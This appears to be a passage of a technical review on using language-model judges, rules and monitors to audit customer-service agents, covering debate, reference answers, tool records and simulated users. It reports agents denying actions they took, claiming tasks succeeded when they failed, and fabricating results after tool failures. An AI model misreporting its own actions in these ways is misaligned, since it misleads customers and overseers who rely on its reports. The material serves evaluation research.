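Much of the benefit of debate came from the evidence it delivered. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation that matched the text. Judges did worse when they saw only the arguments and better when they saw only the quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that, without verified quotations, a debater could invent a version of the story. Their model judges sometimes trusted unverified quotations despite instructions not to. A judge auditing a shop's agent could make the same mistake with a policy the agent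 claims to quote.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the comparison to nine tasks, three of which withheld an article from the judge. On those three, all four judge models did best when they could read the article. Without it, all but the weakest did better with debate than when answering alone. On the other tasks, which had no article to withhold, debate gave judges weaker than the debaters little or no advantage over answering alone.

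Kenton and colleagues regard the hidden article as an artificial restriction, because people supervising a very capable model may lack its skills rather than its documents. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites the same concern and uses several kinds of disadvantage instead of one. When a company audits its own agent, though, the judge's usual problem is a missing document, which the company can supply. The 2024 results suggest this would work better than asking the agent, or two agents, to argue about the document's contents.

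### What carries over to live dialogue

None of these experiments used customer conversations with an agent that looks things up and takes actions. The closest test used HaluEval's dialogues, where seeing the evidence raised balanced accuracy by only 0.025. Expecting a gain of 0.2 in a call centre means extrapolating from results on single claims, summaries and answers.

The extrapolation is plausible for a case like order 118, where the returns policy and the list of tool calls are short and the judge can check the agent's claims against them with a simple comparison. It is less plausible when the evidence is a long series of database queries, since Opus 5.5 missed a quarter of wrong answers even when it could read the queries.

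In the experiments, the researchers knew which document belonged to each answer. A company has to find the policy that applied on the day of the conversation, and a plausible but wrong document can make the judge perform worse than it would with no document.

Unsupported claims are also rarer in a mature service than in LLM-AggreFact, where they made up half of the claims. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 claims are unsupported and that the judge performs as Gemini 2.5 Flash did on LLM-AggreFact. Without the evidence, it would catch about 12 of them and wrongly flag about 421 sound claims. With the evidence, it would catch about 15 and wrongly flag 147. Reviewers would have far fewer flags to check, but about ten in eleven would still be false alarms.

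## When extra information misleads the judge

Many companies already have a reference answer for each of their test questions, and they can give it to the judge in place of the source documents or alongside them. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues reported on this method, called reference-guided grading, in their 2023 paper on language models as judges. On some tasks the reference answer helps a judge even more than the source documents do, but on others it removes most of the benefit of the source documents.

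### Where a reference answer helps

FRANK, the set of labelled news summaries, also includes a human-written summary of each article. Kumar and colleagues used these as reference answers for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| What the judge received besides the summary | Balanced accuracy | Precision | Correct sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.565 | 0.544 | 80% |
| Reference summary | 0.552 | 0.535 | 85% |
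| Article | 0.769 | 0.739 | 31% |
| Article and reference summary | 0.618 | 0.579 | 70% |

Giving the judge a correct summary along with the article removed 82% of the precision gained from the article alone. The judge caught more of the faulty sentences (93% against 84%) but flagged more than twice as many correct ones. Two further runs gave almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.619 and 0.627.

The likely reason is that two good summaries of an article select different facts. Suppose an article about a flood reports both an evacuation and the mayor's appeal for volunteers. If the reference summary mentions only the evacuation and the summary under review mentions the appeal, a judge that relies on the reference will find no support for a faithful sentence. The judge also had the article, which supported such sentences, but Kumar and colleagues suspect that it relied on the reference because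 comparing two short texts was easier than searching a long one, though they did not test this.

The reference worked very well on HaluEval, where each question has one correct answer. The same judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.919 with the question and the reference answer, compared with 0.852 with the source knowledge and 0.645 with the question alone. Adding the reference to the source knowledge raised the score by 0.051, to about 0.903. Part of this success is mechanical, because the correct answers under review repeat the reference, and the judge flagged only 4.4% of them. The hallucinated answers are a fairer test. The judge caught 88.2% of those with the reference and 85.0% with the source knowledge, an advantage about half as large as the one in balanced accuracy.

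A reference answer gives the judge one acceptable output for a source. If it is the only acceptable output, the judge can reject any answer that differs from it. If there are others, an answer can differ from the reference and still be acceptable, so the judge has to check it against the source.

Even when a question has one right answer, the reference may not be enough to check the whole reply. Valjakka and colleagues found that a judge may still flag a right answer for including an extra detail, even if the detail is true. Nearly every reply in a conversation contains such details. For order 118, a reference answer of "30 days" would let the judge check the claim about the return window but not the other three claims.

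### When the reference is a sequence of tool calls

A scenario record may also contain the calls that the agent should make. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges benefit from seeing these calls. Its 3,808 synthetic records cover business tasks such as managing contracts or an energy grid. Each record offers the agent 8 to 19 tools and has an expected sequence of two to five calls. The tasks were worded at easy, medium and hard levels, and five language models wrote plans for them without running any tools.

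A program compared each plan with the expected calls and scored its tool choice, argument names, call order and coverage of the request. Six judge models scored the same four things as 0, 0.5 or 1, once with the expected calls and once without. Agreement is 100% minus the average gap between the judge's score and the program's. The table averages the published results for plans by the four open-weight models. These averages reproduce the paper's main differences for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

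| Judge | Agreement without expected calls | Agreement with them | Difference in points | On order alone, without | On order alone, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 85.6% | 89.1% | +3.5 | 79.9% | 84.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.6% | 88.6% | +3.0 | 79.4% | 82.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.6% | 85.8% | +0.2 | 80.1% | 78.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 84.8% | 84.6% | −0.2 | 79.5% | 86.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.4% | 84.9% | −1.5 | 80.7% | 72.3% |
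| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.1% | 82.2% | −3.9 | 80.4% | 64.2% |

These percentages are less impressive than they look. A judge that gave every plan full marks would agree with the program about 84% of the time, because that is the average score the program gave these plans.

For GPT-5.4 and Gemini, the whole loss in agreement with the program comes from the score for the order of the calls. On the other three scores taken together, both models agreed with the program slightly more when they saw the expected calls. Verma and colleagues attribute the loss to over-anchoring, in which the judge relies too heavily on the expected order and penalises plans that would work equally well in a different order.

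The program, however, penalises such plans too. It counts the positions at which the planned tool matches the expected one and divides by the number of expected calls. Suppose the expected sequence for order 118 is to look up the order and then open the policy. An agent that did these in reverse would score 0 out of 2, although either order works. In one of the published examples, a customer asks whether a purchase of $184.73 is unusual for her. The plan has to check the amount and the time of the purchase and then combine the results. Llama 3.3 70B planned the two checks in the opposite order to the expected one and scored 0.33. QwQ-32B gave the plan full marks for order, whether or not it was shown the expected calls.

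This strictness lowers the agreement of any judge that accepts valid alternatives, but it can't by itself explain why agreement falls when the judge sees the expected calls. The program's scores are the same in both conditions, so the judge's scores must have changed. Over-anchoring isn't an obvious explanation either, because a judge that held every plan to the expected order would be scoring as the program does and should agree with it more.

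In the case studies, Gemini scored plans higher when it saw the expected calls. In one, a user with a contaminated cheese asked for the bacterial growth rate, a safe storage temperature and the shelf life. The plan omitted the last step, and the program scored its order at 0.67. Gemini scored the order at 1 with the expected calls and 0.5 without them. Verma and colleagues chose their cases from 1,322 records in which Gemini overrated a plan after seeing the expected calls, so the cases can't show that overrating was typical.

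The averages suggest that excessive generosity doesn't fully explain Gemini's disagreement with the program. Without the expected calls, the judges mostly gave full marks and agreed with the program on order about 80% of the time. A judge that errs only by being too generous can't agree less often than one that always gives full marks. With the expected calls, Gemini's agreement was far lower, at 64.2%, so much of its disagreement must come from scores that were too low. This is consistent with Gemini becoming too strict about order, although the published cases don't illustrate it.

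A control experiment casts doubt on that idea. Verma and colleagues gave Gemini the expected calls from a different task. If Gemini had compared the plans with these calls, most plans should have looked badly wrong. Yet on Llama 3.3 70B's plans, its agreement was the same as with the right calls, 86.4% on medium tasks and 78.9% on hard ones, compared with 92.1% and 84.6% without expected calls. (The main results give 82.2% instead of 78.9% for the same judge, planner and difficulty, so small differences here deserve little weight.) The researchers conclude that Gemini anchors to any reference, whatever its content. But the rest of the prompt could also have made Gemini stricter, because the version with expected calls includes an instruction to check that "required tools" are present, while the other includes an instruction to accept any tool that plausibly helps. A cleaner test would keep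 the wording and remove only the calls.

One annotator reviewed 120 hard records and accepted the program's order score in 97.5% of them. This suggests the program scored order correctly, although the annotator saw the expected calls and the program's score before deciding whether to agree, and may have anchored on them. The researchers compared the annotator's verdicts only with those of judges that had seen the expected calls, so the study doesn't show whether the calls moved Gemini away from human judgment.

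The effect on GPT-5.4 and Gemini is probably real, but its cause is unclear. A company with its own test scenarios would be safer specifying which calls are necessary and which must come before others than giving the judge a single sequence.

### The wrong source and the judge's own guess

A reference answer at least concerns the right question. A company that attaches documents to conversations automatically will sometimes attach the wrong one. Kumar and colleagues imitated this by giving the judge the source for a different RAGTruth answer, of the same type and length. False alarms rose from 12.4 per error-free answer with no source to 20.9 with the wrong one. With the right source there were 7.5. (The first figure comes from 100 error-free answers and the second from 50.)

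The share of marked errors that the judge found also rose, from 60.7% to 76.1%, although the researchers had predicted almost no change. They explain that the judge flagged more text, and some of the extra flags landed on errors by chance. Such a flag would be of little use to an engineer because the judge would be citing a document unrelated to the reply.

Irrelevant documents misled the judge far less when the right source was among them. So if a company is unsure which document applies, giving the judge all the candidates may be better than choosing one. However, the experiment did not include documents that closely resemble the right one, such as last year's returns policy, which would be harder to ignore than a text on another subject.

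Seeing the question made the blind judge flag correct answers more often on HaluEval, although Kumar and colleagues had expected it to help. They suspect that the judge, which had no reference, made one up.

Another of their results doesn't fit this explanation well. When they asked the blind judge, which had no source, to restate the relevant facts before grading, it flagged 43% of correct answers instead of 54%, and its recall fell from 0.83 to 0.65. If an unspoken guess had caused the false alarms, writing the guess down should hardly have reduced them. The researchers suspect that the judge confirmed its own reconstruction of the facts, which it may have based partly on the answer it was grading.

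Hiding the question is rarely an option when judging a conversation, because an answer like "he was 25 years old" can't be understood without it. Supplying the source knowledge as well is more practical. When the judge had both the question and the source knowledge, it flagged 15% of the correct answers, compared with 20% when it had the answer alone.

### Other people's answers

A conversation record can also contain opinions. A customer may write that everyone on a forum got 60 days, or a second agent may comment on the first one's draft. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) measured how such opinions affect a judge.

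In their experiment, a language model answered a question in one to three sentences, read the views of six named people, and answered again. The six people all gave the correct answer, all gave the same wrong answer, or split evenly. For example, all six might wrongly say that cracking your knuckles a lot will give you arthritis. Six judge models then rated the second answer from 1 to 5, once without the six people's views and once with them. The answer was the same both times, so a systematic difference in the ratings had to come from the judge.

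Seeing the six views made their effect on the answer look larger for some judges and smaller for others. An average across judges could hide both shifts, and Guerra and colleagues recommend reporting each judge separately. The same views also affected the models that answered the questions, and wrong views misled those models much more than correct ones helped them.

The ratings were a weak measure even without this problem. The judges gave a 4 or 5 to only 73.3% of answers known to be correct when they couldn't see the benchmark's answer, and to 97.5% when they could. The questions came from multiple-choice tests and had one correct answer, so this finding agrees with the HaluEval result.

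A judge has to read what the customer wrote, including the remark about the forum, but another judge's verdict and a reviewer's comments are unnecessary and easy to leave out.

### What to withhold

Guerra and colleagues compare the problem to clinical trials, where the clinicians who assess patients often don't know which treatment each patient received, because their expectations could affect the assessment. An audit can likewise withhold information that suggests what to expect but isn't evidence of what happened.

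The test condition is the simplest example of information that can mislead the judge. If a company is comparing two ways of retrieving documents, the judge can check whether the agent opened the returns policy without knowing which method was in use. Test names can be just as suggestive. A judge told that a scenario is called "invents policy under pressure" has a strong hint about what it is supposed to find.

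WitnessSim, a simulator for training lawyers, shows how such hints can arise. Vetticaden, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built it in *Reading Between The Lines* to play a witness being questioned before trial, in a deposition. Each witness has one of ten characters. An "inventive" witness makes things up to fill gaps in its knowledge, while a "loquacious" one knows the facts but talks too much. In a blinded comparison, attorneys did not systematically prefer real or simulated testimony. If they had known which testimony was simulated, they might have blamed the software for any odd reply in it.

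The characters' names would be a similar hint. A judge told that a witness is "inventive" might mistake a true but surprising statement for an invention. The judge needs the case materials to check the statement, and the label adds nothing to them. Withholding such labels takes some care because WitnessSim adds the witness's current state and events such as "witness combative" to the prompt of the model that writes the replies, so a judge that received the full prompt log would see them too.

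The evidence for hiding the agent's model name is weaker, since hiding it did not reduce self-preference in the study of medical answers. But it takes almost no effort and prevents a judge from relying on a model's reputation.

The expected outcome is harder to deal with because it comes in the same record as facts the judge needs. The record for order 118 contains facts such as the return window, but its expected outcome is only one acceptable way to handle the conversation. An agent that told the customer she was eight days late and passed her to a human colleague might have done equally well. A judge that checks individual claims should therefore get the facts without the expected outcome, and a separate check can decide whether the agent completed the task.

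### Hindsight

Facts can also mislead the judge when it assesses whether the agent behaved reasonably. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. A judge that knows the hidden facts of a scenario may similarly overestimate how easily the agent could have inferred them.

Suppose a van carrying a customer's parcel breaks down at noon, but the shop's tracking page doesn't show the breakdown until three. At one o'clock the agent checks the page and tells the customer that her parcel will arrive that day. It arrives the next day. If a judge with the whole record is asked whether the agent handled the conversation well, it might report that the agent misled the customer about a delayed delivery. The agent's claim was false, but the agent had checked the only source it had.

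The judge can avoid this by answering narrower questions in separate calls, each with its own material.

| Question | What the judge receives | Verdict on "today" |
|---|---|---|
| Was the claim grounded? | The conversation and the tool record up to one o'clock | Yes |
| Was the claim correct? | The claim and the scenario record | No |
| Could the agent have found out? | What each tool would have returned at one o'clock | No |

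In the first call, the judge gets the same input whether or not the van broke down, so the breakdown cannot influence its verdict. The limit that makes a blind judge unreliable about missing evidence helps here because it also hides the outcome. The separation also guards against leniency. A judge given the 30-day return window may excuse an agent that guessed the figure correctly, but a judge given only what the agent saw has to report that nothing supported it.

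Asking for both verdicts in a single call would be less reliable, because the judge would read about the breakdown before deciding whether the claim was grounded. One verdict could also influence the other, as seems to have happened with the chatbot and user ratings that Liu and colleagues collected in a single call.

Two verdicts don't show whether the agent was careful enough. If the tracking page had shown that it was last updated the day before, a careful agent would have mentioned this, but the claim about today would still have been grounded in the page. For order 118, the answer to the third question is yes, because the agent could have retrieved the policy with one call.

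Developers can also use a simulation to measure hindsight directly. Guerra and colleagues point out that their method, grading the same answer with and without the extra material, applies whenever a judge sees more than the answer. For hindsight, the developers could write pairs of records that share a conversation but differ in one hidden fact, such as whether the van broke down. The judge would see the whole record and say whether the agent had acted reasonably. In a hypothetical example, if the judge faulted the agent in 30 of 100 records with a breakdown and 5 of the 100 without one, the difference of 25 percentage points would be due to facts that the agent could not have known.

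## Errors that appear only across turns or in the tool record

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) includes an example from tests of a deployed food-ordering agent. A coffee shop customer asks for the total of her flat white, then how much caffeine it contains, then whether it is stronger than a latte, and finally writes, "ok cool, just confirm my order". If the agent replies that the order is confirmed, a judge that reads only this reply can't tell whether that is true, because "my order" refers to a proposal from three turns earlier, and the agent may since have lost it or changed the price.

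Several kinds of claim have this problem, and each needs a different record.

| The agent's claim | What may be wrong | Record that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| "Your cart has a flat white and a croissant." | The croissant isn't in the cart, or the customer never asked for it | The cart's contents after each change, and the customer's earlier messages |
| "Your order is confirmed." | The agent placed a different order, or none | The last proposal the customer saw, and the call that placed the order |
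| "I've searched, and none of our branches has oat milk." | The search never ran, or covered only one branch | The log of searches and their results |
| "It's too late for me to do that." | The agent has already done it | The log of completed actions |

The full transcript may not reveal the error either. If the agent mentions the croissant in three replies, the transcript is consistent, and only the cart shows that the croissant is missing.

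*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) often found the error in the last row among simulated banking agents. Typically, a customer asks for a credit withdrawal after the deadline, and the agent processes it but then, when she asks for an exception, tells her that the deadline has passed. Two judges that could see the executed actions agreed that the agent had denied its own action in 26.1% of the 287 conversations in which it broke a rule. Someone reading only the transcript would have recorded a correct refusal. The agents very rarely made the opposite error of claiming an action they had never taken, as with the refund for order 118. A simple rule found explicit claims of this kind in 0.1% of all conversations.

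### The food-ordering agent

Zhang and colleagues studied an agent that takes orders in English and Mandarin for a coffee brand in Singapore. A program generated test conversations with five to nine customer messages each. A judge model scored every conversation on intent, brand voice and personalisation, and could note a suspected bug. A separate release gate decided whether each conversation passed. Human reviewers then read the transcripts and tool calls.

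In one batch the reviewers found nine recurring problems, of which Zhang and colleagues credit the gate with catching two. In a batch of 100 conversations they confirmed 23 defects, and the gate caught none. This looks like evidence of a very poor judge, but the gate never used the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, returned nothing or broke a fixed check. (The batches also overlap. By their numbering, the first consists of the first 31 conversations of the second. A gate that passed all 100 can't have caught two problems in the first 31, so those catches probably came from a separate log of low judge scores.)

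Zhang and colleagues reviewed the judge's output for 220 conversations and found suspected-bug notes on 125. By a keyword count, 114 of the notes described a problem with the confirmation step or the cart, and the judge had filed 113 of these under "brand voice". None of the rubric's three categories covered either problem, and brand voice was the loosest. None of the 125 notes made the gate fail a conversation. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the gate failed 121, all because the agent had not responded. It passed all 144 in which the agent responded and the judge wrote a note about quality.

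So the judge often noticed a problem, but the rubric and the gate lost the finding. A better judge model would not have changed the gate's verdicts. The rubric also had no category for the state of the order, guardrails, recovery or safety, which accounted for half of the 30 recurring problems that reviewers identified across all batches. When one customer mentioned that she was allergic to dairy and told the agent to confirm her order anyway, the judge also filed that under brand voice.

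It is less clear how many of the notes were right, because Zhang and colleagues did not match them to the defects reviewers had confirmed. Separately, two annotators independently read 80 conversations from the test corpus and between them flagged 16, or 20%, whereas the judge wrote notes on 57% of the 220. The annotators missed some defects, and the two samples may differ, but the gap suggests that many notes were false alarms. A gate that failed every conversation with a note would have failed more than half of the 220. Connecting the judge to the gate is therefore not enough, and someone also has to measure how often the notes are correct.

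Zhang and colleagues also argue that detection gets worse as a defect spans more of the conversation. They rate detection as medium for a made-up statistic, which is visible in one reply, and close to zero for a confirmation that refers to a lost proposal. But these ratings describe what the whole pipeline reported, and most of the judge's own notes were about cross-turn problems with confirmations and carts. The study is therefore weak evidence that judges can't detect such errors.

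The company that operates the agent ran the study, which covers only that agent and one brand. The test conversations deliberately included many long and complicated orders, and a single analyst established the 23 defects, so the exact detection rates probably won't apply elsewhere. Other companies could still have a gate that doesn't act on its judge's verdicts, and they can check by running a conversation with a known defect through the whole pipeline.

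Zhang and colleagues suggest giving the judge the cart before and after each change, the open proposal, and any allergies the customer has declared. They have not tested this, but these records would show whether the first two claims in the table are true.

### Two judges without the search log

The agent that said Jamie's Confluence page didn't exist, without opening the decisive document, made a claim of the third kind, about a search. The two judges that scored its answer 0.90 and 0.85 had neither the tool record nor the right answer, so the case shows only that a judge without this information can't check a claimed search. GroundEval's conclusion that judge-based evaluation can't detect such failures "by construction" holds only for judges that lack the record. The benchmark did not test a judge that had it.

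GroundEval's own scores for this answer also need some care. Its abstract contrasts the judges' marks with a score of 0.000, while the body of the paper also gives 0.273. The zero is the answer score: the agent said that the page did not exist, and it did. The 0.273 is the trajectory score, which compares the tool record with a list of eleven documents that the search should have covered. The combined score was 0.191, which implies that the search counts for 70% of the total. For grounding, the trajectory score is the relevant one, because a false answer can still come from a thorough search. (The paper is not entirely consistent about it. It describes the agent's coverage of the eleven documents as zero, but 0.273 is what three out of eleven would give.)

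Search tools did not make the agent better at establishing that something was missing. On the benchmark's 39 questions of this type, it averaged 0.359 with the tools and 0.487, which is close to guessing, without them.

### Judges with the tool record

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tested the same model as a judge with and without the tool record. He started from correct runs at a simulated support desk and introduced one fault into each copy. In 200 of the 300 faulty runs, the agent's reply was identical to the one in the correct run. For example, the agent issued a refund without first checking whether the customer was eligible.

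When the judge, Qwen2.5 14B, was given only the request and the reply, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the 200 faulty runs, depending on the type of fault. It flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so it was not detecting the faults. When it was given every step and instructed to check each one, it flagged all 200 faulty runs and none of 100 correct runs.

The judge with the tool record did much worse on the fault that most resembles an ungrounded claim. Mohammadi added an invented sentence to the agent's reply in 50 runs, and the judge caught only nine. Eight of the nine contained the same sentence, an apology with a voucher, which the judge caught every time. In the 42 runs that contained one of the other three invented sentences, it caught only one. In one run it missed, the agent told the customer that it had also cancelled a subscription, but the record shows no cancellation.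 The judge went through all six steps, found the procedure correct and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92.

The record helped the judge check the agent's actions but not its statements. When Mohammadi showed the judge every step but asked it only about the reply, it did little better on the invented sentences and missed some of the procedural faults. He did not test checking the reply separately. Splitting the reply into claims, as VISTA does, would at least make the judge consider the claim about the cancelled subscription separately. The judge, Qwen2.5 14B, is a small model from 2024, and a stronger one might not need the reply to be split.

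Larger models have also struggled with a different question, whether the agent completed its task. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied conversations from the successor to tau-bench in which the agent claimed success but the final database was wrong. These false successes made up nearly half of the failures in the airline and retail tasks. Five judge models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the whole conversations. Advani measured how often each judge rated a false success as more suspicious than a real one, where 0.5 is chance. No judge exceeded 0.65, even with the full task specification. The judges seemed to treat confident closing language as evidence of completion. A simple classifier trained on word frequencies reached about 0.83 on new tasks, but it fell below 0.70 when it was trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the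 reverse.

This is a reason not to assume that a judge will use the tool record just because it has it. But the judges had to decide whether the task was complete, which is harder than checking whether a claimed action took place. The labels also mix these two questions. Advani counted a failed conversation as a false success if the agent's last message contained phrases such as "successfully" and no admission of failure. An agent that refunded the wrong amount and truthfully reported that amount in such a message would count as a false success, although the tool record supports its claim.

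### A rule and a judge that disagree

A program can also check an answer against the tool record. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) present a language for writing rules about tool calls, such as "the agent must search before it answers". To study grounding, they asked three models which file defines a given function or class in one of 16 Python projects. Their rule requires every identifier in the answer, such as a file path or function name, to have appeared in a file the agent opened. They compared this rule with a judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was given the question, tool record and answer, and decided whether the record supported every factual claim.

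Of 1,917 answers, the rule classified 20.9% as grounded and the judge 6.4%. They agreed on 77.6% of the answers, but kappa was only 0.09 because most of that agreement came from answers both rejected. Both rejected about 75% of the answers and both accepted about 2.5%.

| | Rule: grounded | Rule: ungrounded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: grounded | 2.5% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| Judge: ungrounded | 18.4% | 75.2% | 93.6% |
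| Total | 20.9% | 79.1% | 100% |

About six in ten of the answers the judge accepted did not satisfy the rule, so the rule and the judge were testing different things. This contradicts Elkoussy and Perez's conclusion that the judge treats the rule's condition as necessary but not sufficient for grounding, because a necessary condition would hold for every accepted answer.

The rule is more lenient in some ways. An answer that contains no names passes automatically, so "I don't know" counts as grounded. When the models were instructed to answer only from files they had read, refusals made up 92% of the largest model's "grounded" answers. The rule also accepts a wrong answer if the agent opened the wrong file and then named it.

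The rule is stricter in other ways. A single unsupported name fails even a long answer, and a path that the agent saw only in a directory listing doesn't count as supported. Excluding listings makes sense for questions about where a function is, because a listing shows that a file exists but not what is in it. One agent looked at three listings for the plotting library Matplotlib, opened no files, and named a plausible file that didn't contain the function. But a judge might reasonably accept a listing as evidence for the path itself, which may explain some of the answers that only the judge passed. No person labelled these answers for grounding, so it's unclear whether the rule or the judge was more accurate.

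### When a program should replace the judge

A program is a better choice than a judge model when a claim can be checked with a lookup. From the log, a program can determine whether a refund call succeeded, whether the croissant is in the cart and whether the agent opened the policy before quoting it. Like tau-bench's database comparison, these checks give consistent results.

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) made agents' tools fail and had a monitor check each answer before the agent could submit it. An early version of the monitor asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated. Of the 118 answers it rejected, 46 were wrong and 39 were correct. They then wrote code that looks for the answer's main values in the tool outputs and recalculates totals, and they used a model at this stage only to check whether the agent had answered a different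 question. Across 2,100 runs with planned tool failures, fabricated answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8%, and correct ones rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. A stronger model also gave the agents advice during the runs, so the code can't account for the whole improvement.

However, looking for values is a crude test. The code rejects an answer only if none of its main values appears in any tool output. The agent's message about order 118 would probably pass because the delivery date appears, even though the 60 days and the refund do not. Checking each number separately would catch the 60 days but might still accept "three business days" by matching the 3 in "3 March".

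A language model is well suited to extracting what each number refers to, which the program needs as input. A judge could turn the agent's message into statements such as "refund started for order 118", and a program could look for the matching call. The same approach would work for a claimed search. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) classifies a run as fabricated if the logs contain no tool output but the answer asserts a result from a tool. A program can look up the first condition, but checking the second requires interpreting the answer. The paper compares its rule with two judge models on 734 runs and treats the comparison as provisional until people have labelled the runs.

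For some claims, the judge does most of the checking. *CXBench* (2026), a test of customer-service agents in regulated industries, uses fixed checks alongside a GPT-5.6 Sol judge that looks for problems such as missing disclosures and unsupported promises about outcomes. The judge must cite an event in the record for every finding, and an agent that fails any requirement, however minor, fails the judge's part of the test. The coffee agent's gate was not connected to its judge in this way.

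A program also catches only the faults that someone thought to write a rule for. Mohammadi's eight rules caught every fault of four types and none of the other two. They missed all the invented promises because no rule checked the reply. He later added a rule that required a fixed set of steps, which caught all 50 faults of the other missed type. But it also flagged 27 of 47 runs by a language-model agent that the original rules had passed. A required sequence, like a reference answer, can rule out acceptable alternatives.

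If a tool record gives no sign that data is missing, neither a program nor a judge can detect the gap from the record alone. In one run that Kaynar and colleagues describe, a tool returned only half the rows of a table. The agent added them up and reported revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750. Kaynar and colleagues call this a fabrication, but the agent's total matched the rows it had received, so the claim was grounded but false. They counted fabrications in 38.3% of runs with this kind of partial data when there was no monitor, and in 40.7% when the monitor's final check used only code. Catching the error requires the complete table, which a simulation can supply from the scenario record.

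## Checking the simulator, the judge and the reported error rate

If a shop runs 1,000 simulated conversations and its judge reports a fault in 60, the agent's true error rate may be well above or below 6%. The simulated customer may have caused some of those faults, and the judge will have missed other faults and flagged some sound replies.

### When the simulated customer is at fault

If the agent in the order-118 test asks for the email address on the customer's account, the simulated customer should say she doesn't know, because her part of the record contains no address. A language model playing her may make one up instead. The agent then searches for an account that doesn't exist, and the judge counts the failure against the agent. The simulated customer might also confirm a detail the agent got wrong. If she volunteers a fact the agent should have asked for, the agent passes too easily.

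*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) audits the simulated user in Thinkingbox, a Microsoft test environment with 507 business tasks. As in tau-bench, a program checks the final records, so an agent fails if it records an address that the simulated user invented.

GPT-5.4-mini plays the user. It receives the opening request, a short list of facts it may disclose, and the visible conversation. Its instructions are to copy names, numbers and dates word for word from this material, and to reply "I don't know" if it can't answer. Two judge models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, checked 19,390 of its replies. They counted a reply as ungrounded if it contradicted the material or added an unsupported claim that could change what the agent should do. The judges labelled the replies separately, then debated the 500 on which they disagreed.

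The judges flagged 6.33% of the simulated user's replies, but this is not its error rate, because human reviewers rejected many of the flags. Li and colleagues gave two reviewers 60 flagged and 60 unflagged replies without the judges' labels. Both reviewers found all the unflagged replies sound, but one upheld only 32 of the 60 flags and the other only 30. The published agreement rates suggest that they upheld 34 after discussing their disagreements.

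Half of this sample comes from a group that makes up only 6% of all replies, so the share of faulty replies in the sample greatly overstates the share in the whole set. Weighting each group by its real size gives 0.0633 × 34/60, or about 3.6%. This estimate is still uncertain, mainly because finding no fault in 60 of the replies the judges passed is compatible with a fault rate of up to 6% in that group, which would add more than five percentage points to the total.

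An error rate of a few percent per reply affects a larger share of conversations, because each conversation has several replies. Of the conversations in which the simulated user wrote anything after its opening request, 9.77% contained at least one flagged reply. If about half of the flags are right, roughly one conversation in twenty contains a real mistake by the simulated user, which is close to the 6% that the shop's judge reported for the agent.

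These mistakes also don't affect all agents equally. The judges flagged 0.4% of the simulated user's replies to Qwen3.6-27B and 23.9% of those to GPT-5.2. An agent that asks for details missing from the record gives the simulated user more chances to invent them, which may explain part of the gap. People have not checked the figures for individual agents, but if the gap is even partly real, the simulated user's mistakes won't cancel out when a company compares two agents.

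The audit also misses some false agreement, because anything the agent has already said counts as support for the user's reply. If the agent writes, "You've already posted the shoes back, haven't you?" and the user says yes, the reply passes unless her record contradicts it. An invented fact also counts as grounded when she repeats it later. A stricter audit would accept an agent's statement as support only if it came from a tool result. The shop could then set aside any conversation with a faulty user reply and run it again, instead of counting it against the agent.

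The agent's success rate is a poor substitute for such an audit, because a user who leaks her whole record in the first message makes the task easier. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, therefore score the simulated user's behaviour separately. A judge checks whether the user was faithful to her record and consistent, followed the rules on what to reveal, pursued all her goals, and kept to the required format. A conversation passes one of these four parts only if it meets every yes-or-no check within it. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the four pass rates:

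score = 4 / (1/S_faith + 1/S_policy + 1/S_goal + 1/S_format).

If three of the rates are 0.9 and faithfulness is 0.3, the ordinary average is 0.75 but the harmonic mean is 0.60. A simulated user that often invents facts therefore can't make up for it with good formatting.

ARGUS is also a way of building simulated users. It keeps the user's remaining goals in a list outside the language model, which can change the list only through four fixed operations. With Qwen3-MoE-235B as the user in airline tasks, this raised the behaviour score from 75.1 to 87.0, while the agent's success rate *fell* from 47.2% to 42.4%. One possible explanation is that shortcuts by the original user had been helping the agent. On retail tasks, however, the behaviour score and the success rate both rose. (The same Qwen model also played the agent and judged the user's behaviour, so self-preference may have affected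 the scores, although Zheng and colleagues report strong agreement with human experts.)

### Realistic users and correct rankings

A simulated user can stay consistent with its record and still not behave like a real customer. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which people solved a maths problem with a language-model tutor or wrote a document with an assistant, and then rated it out of ten. They also had GPT-4o play the user with the same nine assistants, and a rater model scored those conversations.

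With a basic prompt, GPT-4o wrote long, polite messages that spelled out its reasoning, which real students rarely do. The ratings from its tutoring conversations had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the human ratings. This rose to 0.77 when GPT-4o also received a profile of a real user. For document writing, profiles raised the correlation from 0.55 to 0.70. In tutoring, the most useful part of the profile described how the person interacted, such as their message length and how often they asked for clarification.

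These correlations come from averages. The tutoring correlation of 0.77 is based on 27 points, one for each assistant at each of three difficulty levels, and has an approximate 95% interval of 0.55 to 0.89. Individual ratings are much harder to predict. When two people worked on the same problem with the same tutor, their ratings differed by more than one point in 56% of cases. In document writing, people rated all the assistants about equally except two small models, Phi-3 small and medium, so the correlation there may mostly reflect the difference between those two and the rest.

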